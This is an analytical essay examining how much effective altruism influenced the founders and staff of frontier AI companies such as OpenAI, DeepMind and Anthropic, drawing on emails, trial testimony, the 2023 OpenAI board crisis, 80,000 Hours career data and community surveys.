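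Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, is the founder whose public writing changed most after Bostrom's book appeared. In February 2014 he wrote a mostly hopeful blog post in which he recommended AI as a technology people were probably ignoring and wondered whether machines might one day be creative or conscious. A year later, in "Machine intelligence, part 1", he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the topic and gave a version of its argument that a machine was more likely to wipe people out through indifference than through malice.

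The book is therefore a plausible cause of Altman's alarm, though not of his interest in AI. Some effective altruists also read his drafts. In the second part, published in March 2015, Altman thanked Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's institute, and Dario Amodei, whom he singled out, among others, for reading drafts of both posts. These readers may have improved the argument or made it more frightening. But Altman had presumably chosen the subject before he sent them a draft, and Karnofsky was himself only beginning to accept the idea.

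Musk was worried about AI before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published. Both he and Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, have described a conversation they had at SpaceX in about 2012. Musk said that a colony on Mars would give people somewhere to go if AI turned on them, and Hassabis replied that the AI could follow them there. Musk then invested in DeepMind. In June 2014, a few weeks before the book came out, he told CNBC that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on a potentially dangerous technology. In August he recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The book seems to have strengthened a fear he had already picked up, partly from Hassabis.

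Musk acted on his concern about AI in January 2015, when he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for safety research. The donation paid for most of the grants competition that Amodei later helped Open Philanthropy judge. In August 2015, Musk joined Bostrom on a panel at an effective altruism conference in California. He had certainly encountered the movement before he co-founded OpenAI that December, but he had been worried about AI for at least a year by then.

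Altman and Musk planned OpenAI in emails that later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit against the company. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". In June he proposed making safety a central requirement and suggested five people to govern the project: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. Moskovitz was already the main funder of Open Philanthropy, but he was also a rich technology founder like the others on the list, and he didn't become a founder of OpenAI.

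These emails are mainly about danger and control. Altman didn't compare OpenAI with other ways of doing good or appeal to the interests of future generations. This is moderately good evidence against EA influence, since he was writing privately at the time of the decision. But Mills's point about audiences applies here too, because Altman wanted Musk's money and knew that Musk feared both AI and Google. Musk's lawsuit later alleged that Altman had only claimed to share his concerns. The February blog post makes that allegation harder to believe, because Altman had already told the general public much the same.

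At the 2026 trial, Altman gave a similar reason for founding OpenAI. He said the founders did not think any one person should control artificial general intelligence, "no matter how good their intents are" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). He was defending himself against Musk, who, he said, had wanted control and had suggested that it might pass to his children. But the 2015 emails support his claim that the founders feared concentrated control, although the person they first feared was at Google.

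### Brockman and Sutskever

Brockman wrote in 2016 that he had read Alan Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines after leaving school and been captivated by it. He then spent several years building Stripe, and left in 2015 partly because he wanted to work on AI. Sutskever had studied under the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, co-written the 2012 paper that convinced many researchers that deep neural networks worked, and then gone to Google. In July 2015, both men attended a dinner with Altman, Musk, Dario Amodei and others to discuss whether a new laboratory could still compete.

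They signed OpenAI's launch announcement that December, writing that it was equally hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit society and how much it could damage it. Neither man is known to have said anything about EA at the time, and their careers are enough to explain their interest in building AI.

Within weeks of OpenAI's launch, an argument from the rationalist community reached its founders. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, whose blog Slate Star Codex had many rationalist and EA readers, published a post called "Should AI Be Open?" He worried that a careless or malicious developer could use any discoveries OpenAI gave away to build a dangerous AI first. Somebody sent the post to Musk, who passed it on. In an email of 2 January 2016, Sutskever answered that OpenAI would have to "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He thought that everyone should benefit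 from AI, but that OpenAI didn't have to share the science.

In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the structure Musk wanted could give him absolute control over AI, although the founders had created OpenAI partly to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive, and whether AI was really his main motivation. The message is more candid than most documents about any of the founders, since it risked a quarrel with the two people Sutskever and Brockman most depended on. They did not appeal to EA in their argument.

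### Musk's "close match"

In August 2022 MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, which argues for longtermism. Musk recommended it on Twitter and called it "a close match for my philosophy". Many people have since described Musk as a longtermist, and some have treated the tweet as a sign that EA shaped his companies.

By August 2022 Musk had already made almost all the decisions that longtermism might explain. He had founded SpaceX in 2002 and argued for years that humanity should settle Mars in case something destroyed civilisation on Earth. He had also invested in DeepMind, paid for safety research and helped to start OpenAI. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports that he gave OpenAI about $38 million. MacAskill's book can't have caused any of these decisions. Musk wrote that it matched a philosophy he already held, as one would expect if older influences,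 such as the science fiction he read as a boy, had given him similar views.

Musk also knew MacAskill personally by then. In March 2022, when Musk was considering buying Twitter, MacAskill messaged him that Bankman-Fried might want to join in. Musk asked whether Bankman-Fried had "huge amounts of money". Recommending an acquaintance's book is an easy favour for a famous person, so the tweet is weak evidence of what Musk believed and even weaker evidence of why he acted.

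If Musk's views had really changed, his later actions should have changed too. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. That same month he incorporated xAI to train such systems himself. He said the company would make AI safe by making it extremely curious, because it would then find humanity too interesting to destroy. Safety researchers in EA have generally not pursued this idea. In February 2025, while working for the US government, he boasted of feeding its foreign aid agency "into the wood chipper". A longtermist could in principle defend that, but an effective altruist who compares charities by lives saved would find it very hard to defend.

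OpenAI's lawyers have a less flattering explanation of Musk's conduct. Musk testified that he had talked to "anyone and everyone" about AI safety, and remembered his brother calling it a "buzzkill". Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that William Savitt, OpenAI's lead counsel, implied through hours of questioning that Musk's concerns became sharper whenever somebody else was in charge. As opposing counsel, Savitt had a reason to discredit Musk, and Musk's remarks to CNBC in 2014 came long before he had any quarrel with OpenAI, but several events fit Savitt's account.

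Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI said his departure would remove a potential conflict with Tesla, his car company, which was becoming more focused on AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Altman later testified that Musk had lost faith, and that the court saw an email in which Musk doubted OpenAI would ever be a "serious counterweight" to DeepMind. At a farewell meeting with 50 or 60 employees, Musk said he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. When Joshua Achiam, a young safety researcher, told him the plan sounded like an unsafe race, Musk called him a jackass.

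Achiam recounted this at the 2026 trial and added that Musk was simply upset at being challenged. Two colleagues, Amodei and David Luan, later gave Achiam a small golden statue of a donkey's hindquarters inscribed "never stop being a jackass for safety", according to *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

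Musk is a poor example of late adoption. He praised a longtermist book once, after twenty years of saying similar things about Mars, but he did not join the movement or visibly change his plans. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, seems to continue what he wanted to do at Tesla in 2018.

### Whether founders needed EA

DeepMind is enough to show that people could found a frontier AI company without EA. Its founders and first investors acted before the movement had a name, and there is no sign that any of them was thinking of GiveWell or Peter Singer. OpenAI's founders knew some effective altruists, but the motives recorded in their documents explain the company's founding well enough: fear of dangerous AI, distrust of Google and excitement about neural networks.

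Nearly all of these people also met related ideas outside effective altruism, which makes the comparison less clear. Yudkowsky's institute gave Legg a prize, ran the conference where DeepMind's founders met Thiel, and alerted Tallinn to the risks of AI. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in general AI, "helped deepmind get funded" and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning against what OpenAI was doing and would hate the credit. His claim about DeepMind still fits the events of 2010, but there is less evidence for the one about OpenAI beyond Yudkowsky's influence on Bostrom and Altman's thanks to Muehlhauser.

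These founders can therefore serve as a comparison group for the influence of EA as a movement, but they are a bad one for the influence of the broader idea that AI might destroy humanity. Testing that would require people who built advanced AI without worrying about it. Google Brain, the AI research group that Google started in 2011, comes close. Tallinn told Palladium that it had no safety researchers and a culture "effectively against talking about safety", although its head, Jeff Dean, basically acknowledged the problem. Its researchers still helped to invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, so excellent AI research evidently doesn't require EA or fear of AI.

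A start-up may need outside investors, whereas Google could fund its researchers from advertising revenue. In 2010 few investors would have put money into a company that promised general intelligence and had no product. The people most willing to do so already believed that generally intelligent machines were possible and would matter enormously, and the Singularity Institute had brought many of them together. By 2023, when Musk founded xAI, the commercial success of ChatGPT had given ordinary investors a reason to fund AI companies.

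EA may still have mattered at Anthropic. Dario Amodei could have founded an AI company without it, as Altman and Hassabis did, but four companies that differ in many ways are too few to show whether he would have built one around safety.

### The $30 million grant

Effective altruism's institutional ties to OpenAI began in March 2017, fifteen months after OpenAI launched. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about funding safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support of $10 million a year for three years, for which it received no shares. Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. He planned to visit about once a week and would oversee safety and governance work with another director.

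Open Philanthropy reasoned, in a way typical of EA, that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI might have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks, so even a small chance of improving its decisions could be worth a lot. The published case for the grant rests mainly on the partnership and much less on what OpenAI would do with the money. Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the seat was meant to help with governance "at a crucial early time", as quoted in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*.

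OpenAI did not come into being because of Open Philanthropy's grant, and it probably could have survived without it. OpenAI has said that its nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. On those figures, Open Philanthropy provided at most about a quarter of the donations. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, an anonymised contributor rejected the idea that the grant had brought OpenAI into being. The contributor said that Altman wasn't selling a board seat to escape a worse deal elsewhere, and that his attitude was closer to "we'd love to have you. no worries if not."

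Critics asked at the time what OpenAI gained from Open Philanthropy's grant. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that if the money made little difference to OpenAI, it must be getting something else, most obviously the endorsement of a respected funder of safety work. That is plausible, and would mean that OpenAI influenced EA's view of AI companies as well as being influenced by EA. It doesn't show that either side was insincere, since an organisation can want both money for safety research and the reputation that comes with it.

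Karnofsky's influence on OpenAI is harder to establish. Open Philanthropy wrote that OpenAI's leaders seemed "highly value-aligned" with it, but that it had disagreed with their early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible. By March 2017, Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, because OpenAI had since written that it might have to keep some technologies private for safety. Sutskever's email shows that he had already accepted this in January 2016, more than a year before the grant, so Karnofsky's board seat could not have contributed to that change of mind. A rationalist blog post may have contributed to it.

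The forum contributor said that Karnofsky made room on the board for safety and governance concerns, and that his effect is very hard to separate from what would have happened anyway. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife co-founded Anthropic. By then EA ideas had also spread among OpenAI's employees. Karen Hao describes many of OpenAI's safety staff as early adherents in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI* (2025).

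Altman took the grant and worked with people from the EA movement, but there is no record of him calling himself an effective altruist, and people in EA did not generally regard him as one. In the spring of 2023, a few months after Bankman-Fried's fraud damaged EA's reputation, Altman called EA "an incredibly flawed movement" that showed "very weird emergent behavior". By November, three of the five other members of OpenAI's board had ties to the movement.

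### Who removed Altman, and why

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, most of them for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

Many people immediately blamed EA. Four days after the dismissal, Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) set out the directors' connections:

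- **Helen Toner** had worked at Open Philanthropy and was director of strategy at a Georgetown University think tank that it funded.
- **Tasha McCauley** sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main organisations, and MacAskill had named her as one of its senior figures.
- **Adam D'Angelo**, the chief executive of the website Quora, had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of his software company.

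OpenAI had told a journalist two months earlier that "none of our board members are effective altruists". The directors might not have called themselves effective altruists, but the statement was misleading about Toner's and McCauley's jobs. D'Angelo's connection to effective altruism is much weaker, because people work with rich former colleagues for many reasons. Tallinn told Semafor that the crisis showed how fragile "voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" were. He knew the movement well, but he wasn't on the board and said he was still confused about what had happened.

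The three directors could not have done it alone. OpenAI's board had six members, including Altman and Brockman, so a majority needed four votes:

$$3 \text{ directors with EA ties} + 1 \text{ (Sutskever)} = 4 > \tfrac{6}{2}$$

Sutskever cast the fourth vote to remove Altman. He had been considering removing him for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which records his sworn testimony of 1 October 2025. At the start of a 52-page memo to the three directors, he wrote that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying" and set executives against one another. He thought Altman should be dismissed. At least one of the three, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots.

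Sutskever worried about the safety of AI, but he was hardly acting for EA. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him about Toner's past at Open Philanthropy, Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of it. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board. A few weeks later Sutskever and Toner both voted against Altman.

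Sutskever's testimony confirming the accusations is also more believable because it went against his interests. He still owned shares in OpenAI, worth about $7 billion by May 2026 according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He also had reason to play down his part in Altman's dismissal, because in 2023 he had backed down and, to keep the company from being destroyed, signed the letter asking for Altman's return.

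The other directors have given much the same reason. Ortutay and O'Brien report that Toner testified there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour to do with Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) quotes a joint public statement that she and McCauley made in March 2024, after an outside investigation of the dismissal had ended. They wrote that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for two of the days between Altman's dismissal and return, wrote at the time that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety.

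The law firm WilmerHale carried out that investigation for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust and had described its reasons accurately. It also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. Two months later, Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* that AI companies could not govern themselves. The new directors cited WilmerHale's findings in response, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). But the findings don't contradict the former directors' main complaint that Altman had misled the board itself.

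Altman denies lying and has spoken of "misunderstandings". Much of the evidence against him came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever took most or all of his screenshots from her, so the memo and her own testimony are not independent. He did not check her stories with the other executives involved, and said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The directors believed her, which is enough to explain the dismissal whether or not Altman lied.

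The best evidence for an EA motive comes from what happened after the board dismissed Altman. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if he didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembers Toner replying that destroying OpenAI would be consistent with the mission. That weekend the directors also talked to Dario and Daniela Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic and letting Anthropic's leaders run it. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and Toner seemed to him the most supportive.

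An ordinary company director would be unlikely to say that destroying the company might serve its purpose, or to offer it to a rival overnight. Someone who cares much more about the risks of AI than about OpenAI, as many effective altruists do, might do both. So might a director who took OpenAI's rules literally, because its nonprofit board owed its duty to humanity, not to investors. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with Toner, but he definitely didn't at the time. He didn't know which side had started the discussions with Anthropic, which ended very quickly. There is no evidence that the directors planned a merger before they dismissed Altman.

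Concern about safety and complaints about honesty also overlapped. In testimony reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. A director who expects AI to be an ordinary product would see this as a management problem, but one who thinks AI might kill everybody would find it frightening. Hao writes that, before Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, his concern about the danger similarly made behaviour that others might have considered normal for a Silicon Valley executive seem to him a threat to humanity.

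Complaints about candour probably drove the dismissal, and EA views may have made at least two of the directors less willing to tolerate what they had heard. EA may have mattered more by influencing who sat on the board. Sutskever testified that he had not tried to remove Altman earlier because it wasn't feasible, and that he was waiting until a majority of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several quick departures in 2023 gave him that majority. Toner and McCauley had come to OpenAI through research institutes and charities, where they did not depend on Altman for money or a career. A board full of his start-up friends might have kept him even after reading the same 52 pages.

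## Career advice and recruitment as a route into AI companies

EA may have influenced the people hired by frontier AI companies more than it influenced their founders, because 80,000 Hours exists to change what talented people do for a living. A typical reader finds its website at university, perhaps talks to one of its advisers, and later sees a vacancy on its job board.

As a computer science undergraduate, Ethan Perez came across 80,000 Hours' page on the world's most pressing problems, then read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and decided that AI safety was worth investigating. He is now a research scientist at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*. The order of events fits early influence, but 80,000 Hours chose to publish this story, and a computer science student might have gone into AI anyway. The website may have influenced his decision to work on safety more than his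 decision to work in AI.

Few readers of the 80,000 Hours website speak to one of its advisers. In 2024 the site had 6.6 million visits, and 9,444 people applied for advice, according to 80,000 Hours (2025). Advisers held 1,317 calls, about one for every seven applications. The job board listed 5,498 vacancies, and the organisation knew of 142 people who had found a job or other opportunity through the board that year.

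### What 80,000 Hours has said about AI companies

From about 2017 to 2019, many readers thought 80,000 Hours wanted nearly everyone to work on AI. In early 2020, one of its staff informally polled some committed effective altruists outside the organisation, then asked colleagues the same questions. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, the outsiders thought the organisation valued AI careers, relative to other longtermist work, two to five times as highly as its staff did. Some people may therefore have changed careers because of stronger advice than 80,000 Hours intended to give.

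The organisation also changed its mind about who was suited to safety research. In early 2018, experts told it that a researcher should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning, which was a problem for some of the people it had advised in 2017. It noted that most of them were studying machine learning, which would also prepare them for policy work, engineering or earning to give. Advice about safety could therefore lead someone to learn the skills to build AI even if they never worked on safety.

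In June 2023, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* said that "many roles" at these companies could be highly valuable for reducing risk. By August 2024 the organisation had rewritten the article as *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, changing "many" to "some". Koehler (2024), announcing the new version, wrote that events over the previous year had made 80,000 Hours more worried about such jobs. In that time Altman had been dismissed and reinstated, several senior safety staff had resigned from OpenAI, and the public had learned that OpenAI used financial pressure to stop former employees from criticising it.

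80,000 Hours now sums up its recommendation on working at AI companies as "it's complicated". It favours jobs in safety research, information security, governance and the design of company safety policies. It advises against most others, including marketing, human resources and work on making models more powerful, unless the applicant feels "awesome" about the company's leadership.

The main argument 80,000 Hours gives against joining an AI company is that most jobs there help build powerful systems sooner, leaving less time to make them safe. It finds this argument very strong but not always decisive. Safety research can also speed up AI development, since a model that does what people want is easier to sell, but it may reduce risk more than the faster development increases it. Like Carlsmith, 80,000 Hours thinks a careful company could set an example for the others. Slowing down now might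 even be dangerous if computing power kept growing in the meantime, because progress could then come in a sudden jump.

80,000 Hours rejects the argument, sometimes made by applicants, that taking a harmful job does no extra harm if somebody else would have taken it. It reasons that a company offering someone a job presumably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, and that high salaries suggest good candidates are scarce. It also gives replaceability little weight because it thinks the effect is usually too hard to model.

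80,000 Hours warns applicants that working at an AI company could change their beliefs, and not necessarily through good arguments. It recommends keeping friends outside the company and having enough money to quit. So an organisation that helps people get these jobs takes seriously the possibility that employees will adopt their views after they arrive. In a footnote, it also discloses that it may be biased because Karnofsky has ties to both its largest funder and Anthropic.

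Other effective altruists give blunter advice. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that no leading company has a workable plan for controlling AI smarter than people, that one more researcher is unlikely to make much difference, and that all work at these companies is "net irresponsible". Someone who took the post seriously would turn down a job at Anthropic because of EA, and surveys of AI company employees would miss them.

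In 2025, 80,000 Hours turned its attention to artificial general intelligence, which it thought companies could plausibly develop within a decade. Its headhunters now look for candidates in AI safety and governance, while its job board still lists work on global health and animal welfare but gives it less attention. According to its *Half-year update*, it also planned to publish a new edition of its career guide with Penguin Random House in May 2026, with two added chapters on AI. This focus on AI does not amount to telling everyone to join an AI company, and the podcast listing for 80,000 Hours' *Will AI take power* advertises a discussion of why nonprofits can do more for safety than frontier companies can.

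### Counting changed plans

80,000 Hours has tried for years to measure how many careers it changes. Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) defined a "significant plan change" as a 20% shift in someone's plans that was plausibly attributable to the organisation. It counted 107 by December 2013, 59 of them that year. More than 60 came from the organisation's own impact survey. A 20% shift in a life plan is hard to identify, and "plausibly attributable" is a generous standard for an organisation with an interest in the result.

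The organisation later also graded the changes. It had tracked more than 130 "rated-10" changes by the end of 2018, according to the *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review*. It wanted more "rated-100" changes, which moved people into more senior positions and which it expected to have about ten times the impact. Donors and researchers typically told it that getting someone into such a position one to three years sooner was worth more than $1 million in extra donations.

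Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, then asked some of the people behind the top-rated changes for more detail about what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some of them described its role as much smaller than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organisation's impact on these careers by a factor of two. When 80,000 Hours reviewed its old claims, five changes rated 100 or higher failed its new standard. It called this the most important mistake it had found in 2019.

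The overstatement was worst for people who already had ties to EA. Someone who has friends in the movement, belongs to a university group and has read Bostrom's papers can hear about a job in AI safety in several ways, and each organisation they meet can claim to have changed their career. 80,000 Hours now separates career changes that would not otherwise have happened from those it only made happen sooner. Similarly, Dario Amodei probably only helped Jonah Sinick discover GiveWell sooner.

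| What 80,000 Hours counted | Number | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Significant plan changes, to December 2013 | 107 | A 20% shift plausibly due to 80,000 Hours |
| Top plan changes, 2020 review | 11 (12 added, 1 removed) | A closer investigation of other influences |
| Opportunities found through the job board, 2024 | 142 | The person found the opening on the board |
| Headhunting placements, 2023 to mid-2025 | 24, from 491 searches | The search made some difference to the hire |

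The 2020 figure comes from 80,000 Hours, which also counted 188 changes by a quicker, less thorough method. The job board figure probably understates placements, and the organisation thinks the true number could be up to three times higher. But it may overstate the board's influence, since a person who found a vacancy there could otherwise have seen it on the company's own website.

The headhunting figure is the most convincing because the bar is higher. In the 15 cases from the first half of 2025, the employer hired someone it had not been considering and who had not applied by another route. Across the whole programme, about one search in twenty made a known difference:

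$$\frac{24}{491} \approx 4.9\%$$

These employers included nonprofits as well as companies, so the searches moved at most 24 people into frontier AI companies among the known cases. The employers were also filling staff jobs, so these hires don't explain how anyone came to found a company such as OpenAI.

Even a perfect count of the careers EA changed would not show how much EA changed the companies. Suppose an adviser persuades a physicist to apply to Anthropic, which hires her over an equally good physicist who has never heard of EA. The adviser has changed her career but barely changed Anthropic. The company may change more if the two physicists have different views about safety.

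### What people say influenced them

The largest regular source of self-reports is the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs and anyone in the movement can take. In *EA Survey 2020*, 38.7% of respondents named personal contacts among the things that had most affected their ability to do good, and 37.1% named the 80,000 Hours website. GiveWell came next, with 32.1%.

80,000 Hours reports similar results from the 2024 survey. In that survey, 59% of respondents mentioned 80,000 Hours as an important factor in getting involved in EA, more than mentioned anything else. It came second to personal connections among the largest influences on respondents' ability to have a positive impact, with 34% mentioning it. 80,000 Hours was quoting its own good results, but the figures are believable because they resemble those from 2020.

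Neither question covered why respondents had chosen their jobs. A nurse could get involved in EA through 80,000 Hours, stay in nursing and start giving to malaria charities. All the respondents had also joined the movement and stayed long enough to complete the survey. The survey can help rank the ways people find EA, but it did not sample employees of AI companies, so it cannot show how many of them came through EA.

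Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of whom did longtermist work or were interested in it. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey was by invitation only. Most invitations went to people whom Open Philanthropy or its advisers knew, and whose careers they expected to do a lot of good. Open Philanthropy wanted the results to help it decide which recruitment efforts to fund.

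The survey began by asking respondents what, since they became teenagers, had raised their expected positive impact above that of people with similar abilities and backgrounds. It asked them to "cast as wide a net as possible" and not to limit themselves to EA. Each person then picked the four most important factors. The 217 respondents gave 867 answers, ranging from named friends and books to "Medical school" and "my mom". According to Open Philanthropy, about 45% to 50% of the answers had a clear connection to EA or related ideas, such as rationalism.

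Those figures allow a rough adjustment for what would have happened anyway. Taking the middle of the range, the average respondent named about two EA-related factors out of four:

$$\frac{867 \times 0.475}{217} \approx 1.9$$

If people overstated the influence of EA by a factor of two, as Cotra estimated for 80,000 Hours' top plan changes in 2018, the total falls to the equivalent of

$$1.9 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.95$$

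or about one factor out of four. That is still a lot of influence. But Cotra's discount applied to claims that 80,000 Hours had made about a small number of careers, and it might be too harsh or too lenient for people filling in their own forms. It also corrects for only one problem. EA had touched the lives of nearly everyone in the sample, because that is largely how Open Philanthropy knew them.

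Rose acknowledges that these are mainly success stories. People who encountered the ideas but did something else, and people whom EA put off, are nearly absent. The survey was not anonymous to Open Philanthropy, so respondents knew that a major funder of their field would read their answers. Open Philanthropy suggested that readers mostly ignore its own high score.

In another part of the survey, respondents rated 34 organisations, books and meeting places by how much each had helped them to have a positive impact. OpenAI scored very well when the results gave more weight to people Open Philanthropy thought especially promising, because OpenAI's employees tended to get high weights and to rate their employer highly. Given the question's wording, their ratings show that they thought the job helped them to do good, but don't explain why they took it. Anthropic did not yet exist, and some of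 these employees may have left to start it a few weeks later.

Open Philanthropy found that the median respondent first heard of EA or related ideas at age 20, in about 2015. Most people have not started a career at that age, so EA could have influenced staff early far more often than it could have influenced founders such as Musk or Hassabis, who had already made their big decisions. Another person played some part in the introduction in 79 of the 217 cases, but no individual introduced more than two respondents, so the ideas evidently didn't spread from a few charismatic recruiters.

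Thirteen respondents had found effective altruism's ideas by two separate routes. Some, for example, discovered GiveWell and LessWrong independently and learned only later that the two were connected. Open Philanthropy hadn't asked about this and thought the true number was much higher. Without one of the routes, these people would still have found the ideas through the other.

An elite technical education is also a plausible common cause of involvement in EA and work at AI companies. In Open Philanthropy's survey, 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and 68% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. AI companies look for people with these backgrounds. EA groups were also unusually successful at these universities. According to Rose, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40% to 55% of the impact that respondents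 credited to all EA groups. A gifted mathematician at Stanford could easily meet both an EA organiser and a technology recruiter who would have come whether or not the EA group existed.

### EA among Anthropic's staff

According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many came from EA. The two groups overlap, and "many" could mean a fifth or a half, so the share from EA is unclear. That share has probably fallen since. The company had more than 5,000 employees by November 2026, and it seems unlikely to have kept hiring effective altruists at the same rate when it also needed accountants and salespeople.

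In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes joining as a junior employee in late 2022, when about forty people worked in the office. At lunch someone said that they were all there because they were worried about existential risk. Vendrov's teammate disagreed, saying that some of them thought the technology was really cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, they changed the subject.

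The pause suggests that fear of AI was the expected reason for working at Anthropic, as Mills would have predicted, and that someone who loved the technology might learn not to say so. Vendrov wrote very little down at the time and reconstructed the dialogue from memory, so the details may be unreliable, but he had no obvious reason to invent the teammate.

Vendrov's own decision had little to do with a theory of doing good. He was leaning towards a short contract at OpenAI until one of Anthropic's co-founders told him that serious people in Washington trusted him. He now thinks that was when he decided to join Anthropic. A recruiter also asked whether he wanted to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, as all the co-founders had, and left it unclear whether the job depended on his answer. He said yes. His pledge is therefore poor evidence that he joined because he wanted to give money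 away.

Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for the San Francisco EA conference in early 2026, which is better evidence that the connection lasted. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, found fewer than half as many registrants from four rivals combined, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although some of those companies are large. Location might explain part of the gap, since Google DeepMind is based in London, but OpenAI is based in San Francisco.

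A registration list shows who signed up and which employer they gave, but not who turned up, agreed with the speakers, or was looking for a new job. The three recruiters from Anthropic may have registered only for work. Employees of a company where EA is unpopular may stay away or leave the company's name off the form, and OpenAI has had reasons to dislike EA since its board crisis. Even if the difference between the companies is real, it describes employees in 2026 and isn't evidence of what motivated Anthropic's founders in 2020.

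Older lists would be much more useful, because they could show which employees were interested in EA before they joined.

### Sam Bankman-Fried

The best-known career that EA advice helped to shape was Sam Bankman-Fried's, in finance. He invested in Anthropic through his cryptocurrency businesses but did not found an AI company. His case matters here because it is unusually well documented and is a test of whether a person who talked about EA for a decade meant it.

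Sam Bankman-Fried was already a utilitarian when he encountered effective altruism. His parents, both law professors at Stanford, took utilitarian ideas seriously, and in 2012, as a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he called himself a utilitarian on his blog. He also cared about the suffering of farm animals and had considered working for an animal charity. That year William MacAskill took him to lunch and explained earning to give. Bankman-Fried later said he had asked some animal charities whether they would rather have his time or his money, and that they wanted the money.

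He interned at Jane Street, a trading firm in New York, in the summer of 2013 and joined it full-time the next year. He reportedly gave away about half of his pay, much of it to animal charities and EA organisations. This is strong evidence of early influence, because he followed specific advice and donated for several years when hardly anyone had heard of him.

Bankman-Fried might have gone to Wall Street even without MacAskill's advice. Jane Street recruits mathematically gifted students at his university every year, pays them extremely well and gives them work that resembles the games he loved. Many of his classmates took such jobs without a philosophical reason. The advice probably explains his donations better than his choice of job, though it may have settled his decision against physics and charity work.

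In 2017 Sam Bankman-Fried left Jane Street, worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism and started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. Effective altruists supplied many of its first employees and much of the money it borrowed. In the spring of 2018 most of its managers left after falling out with him over how he ran the firm. He founded the exchange FTX in 2019, became a billionaire, and in early 2022 launched a fund for longtermist projects. That November, customers tried to withdraw their money and FTX could not pay them because Alameda had been spending it.

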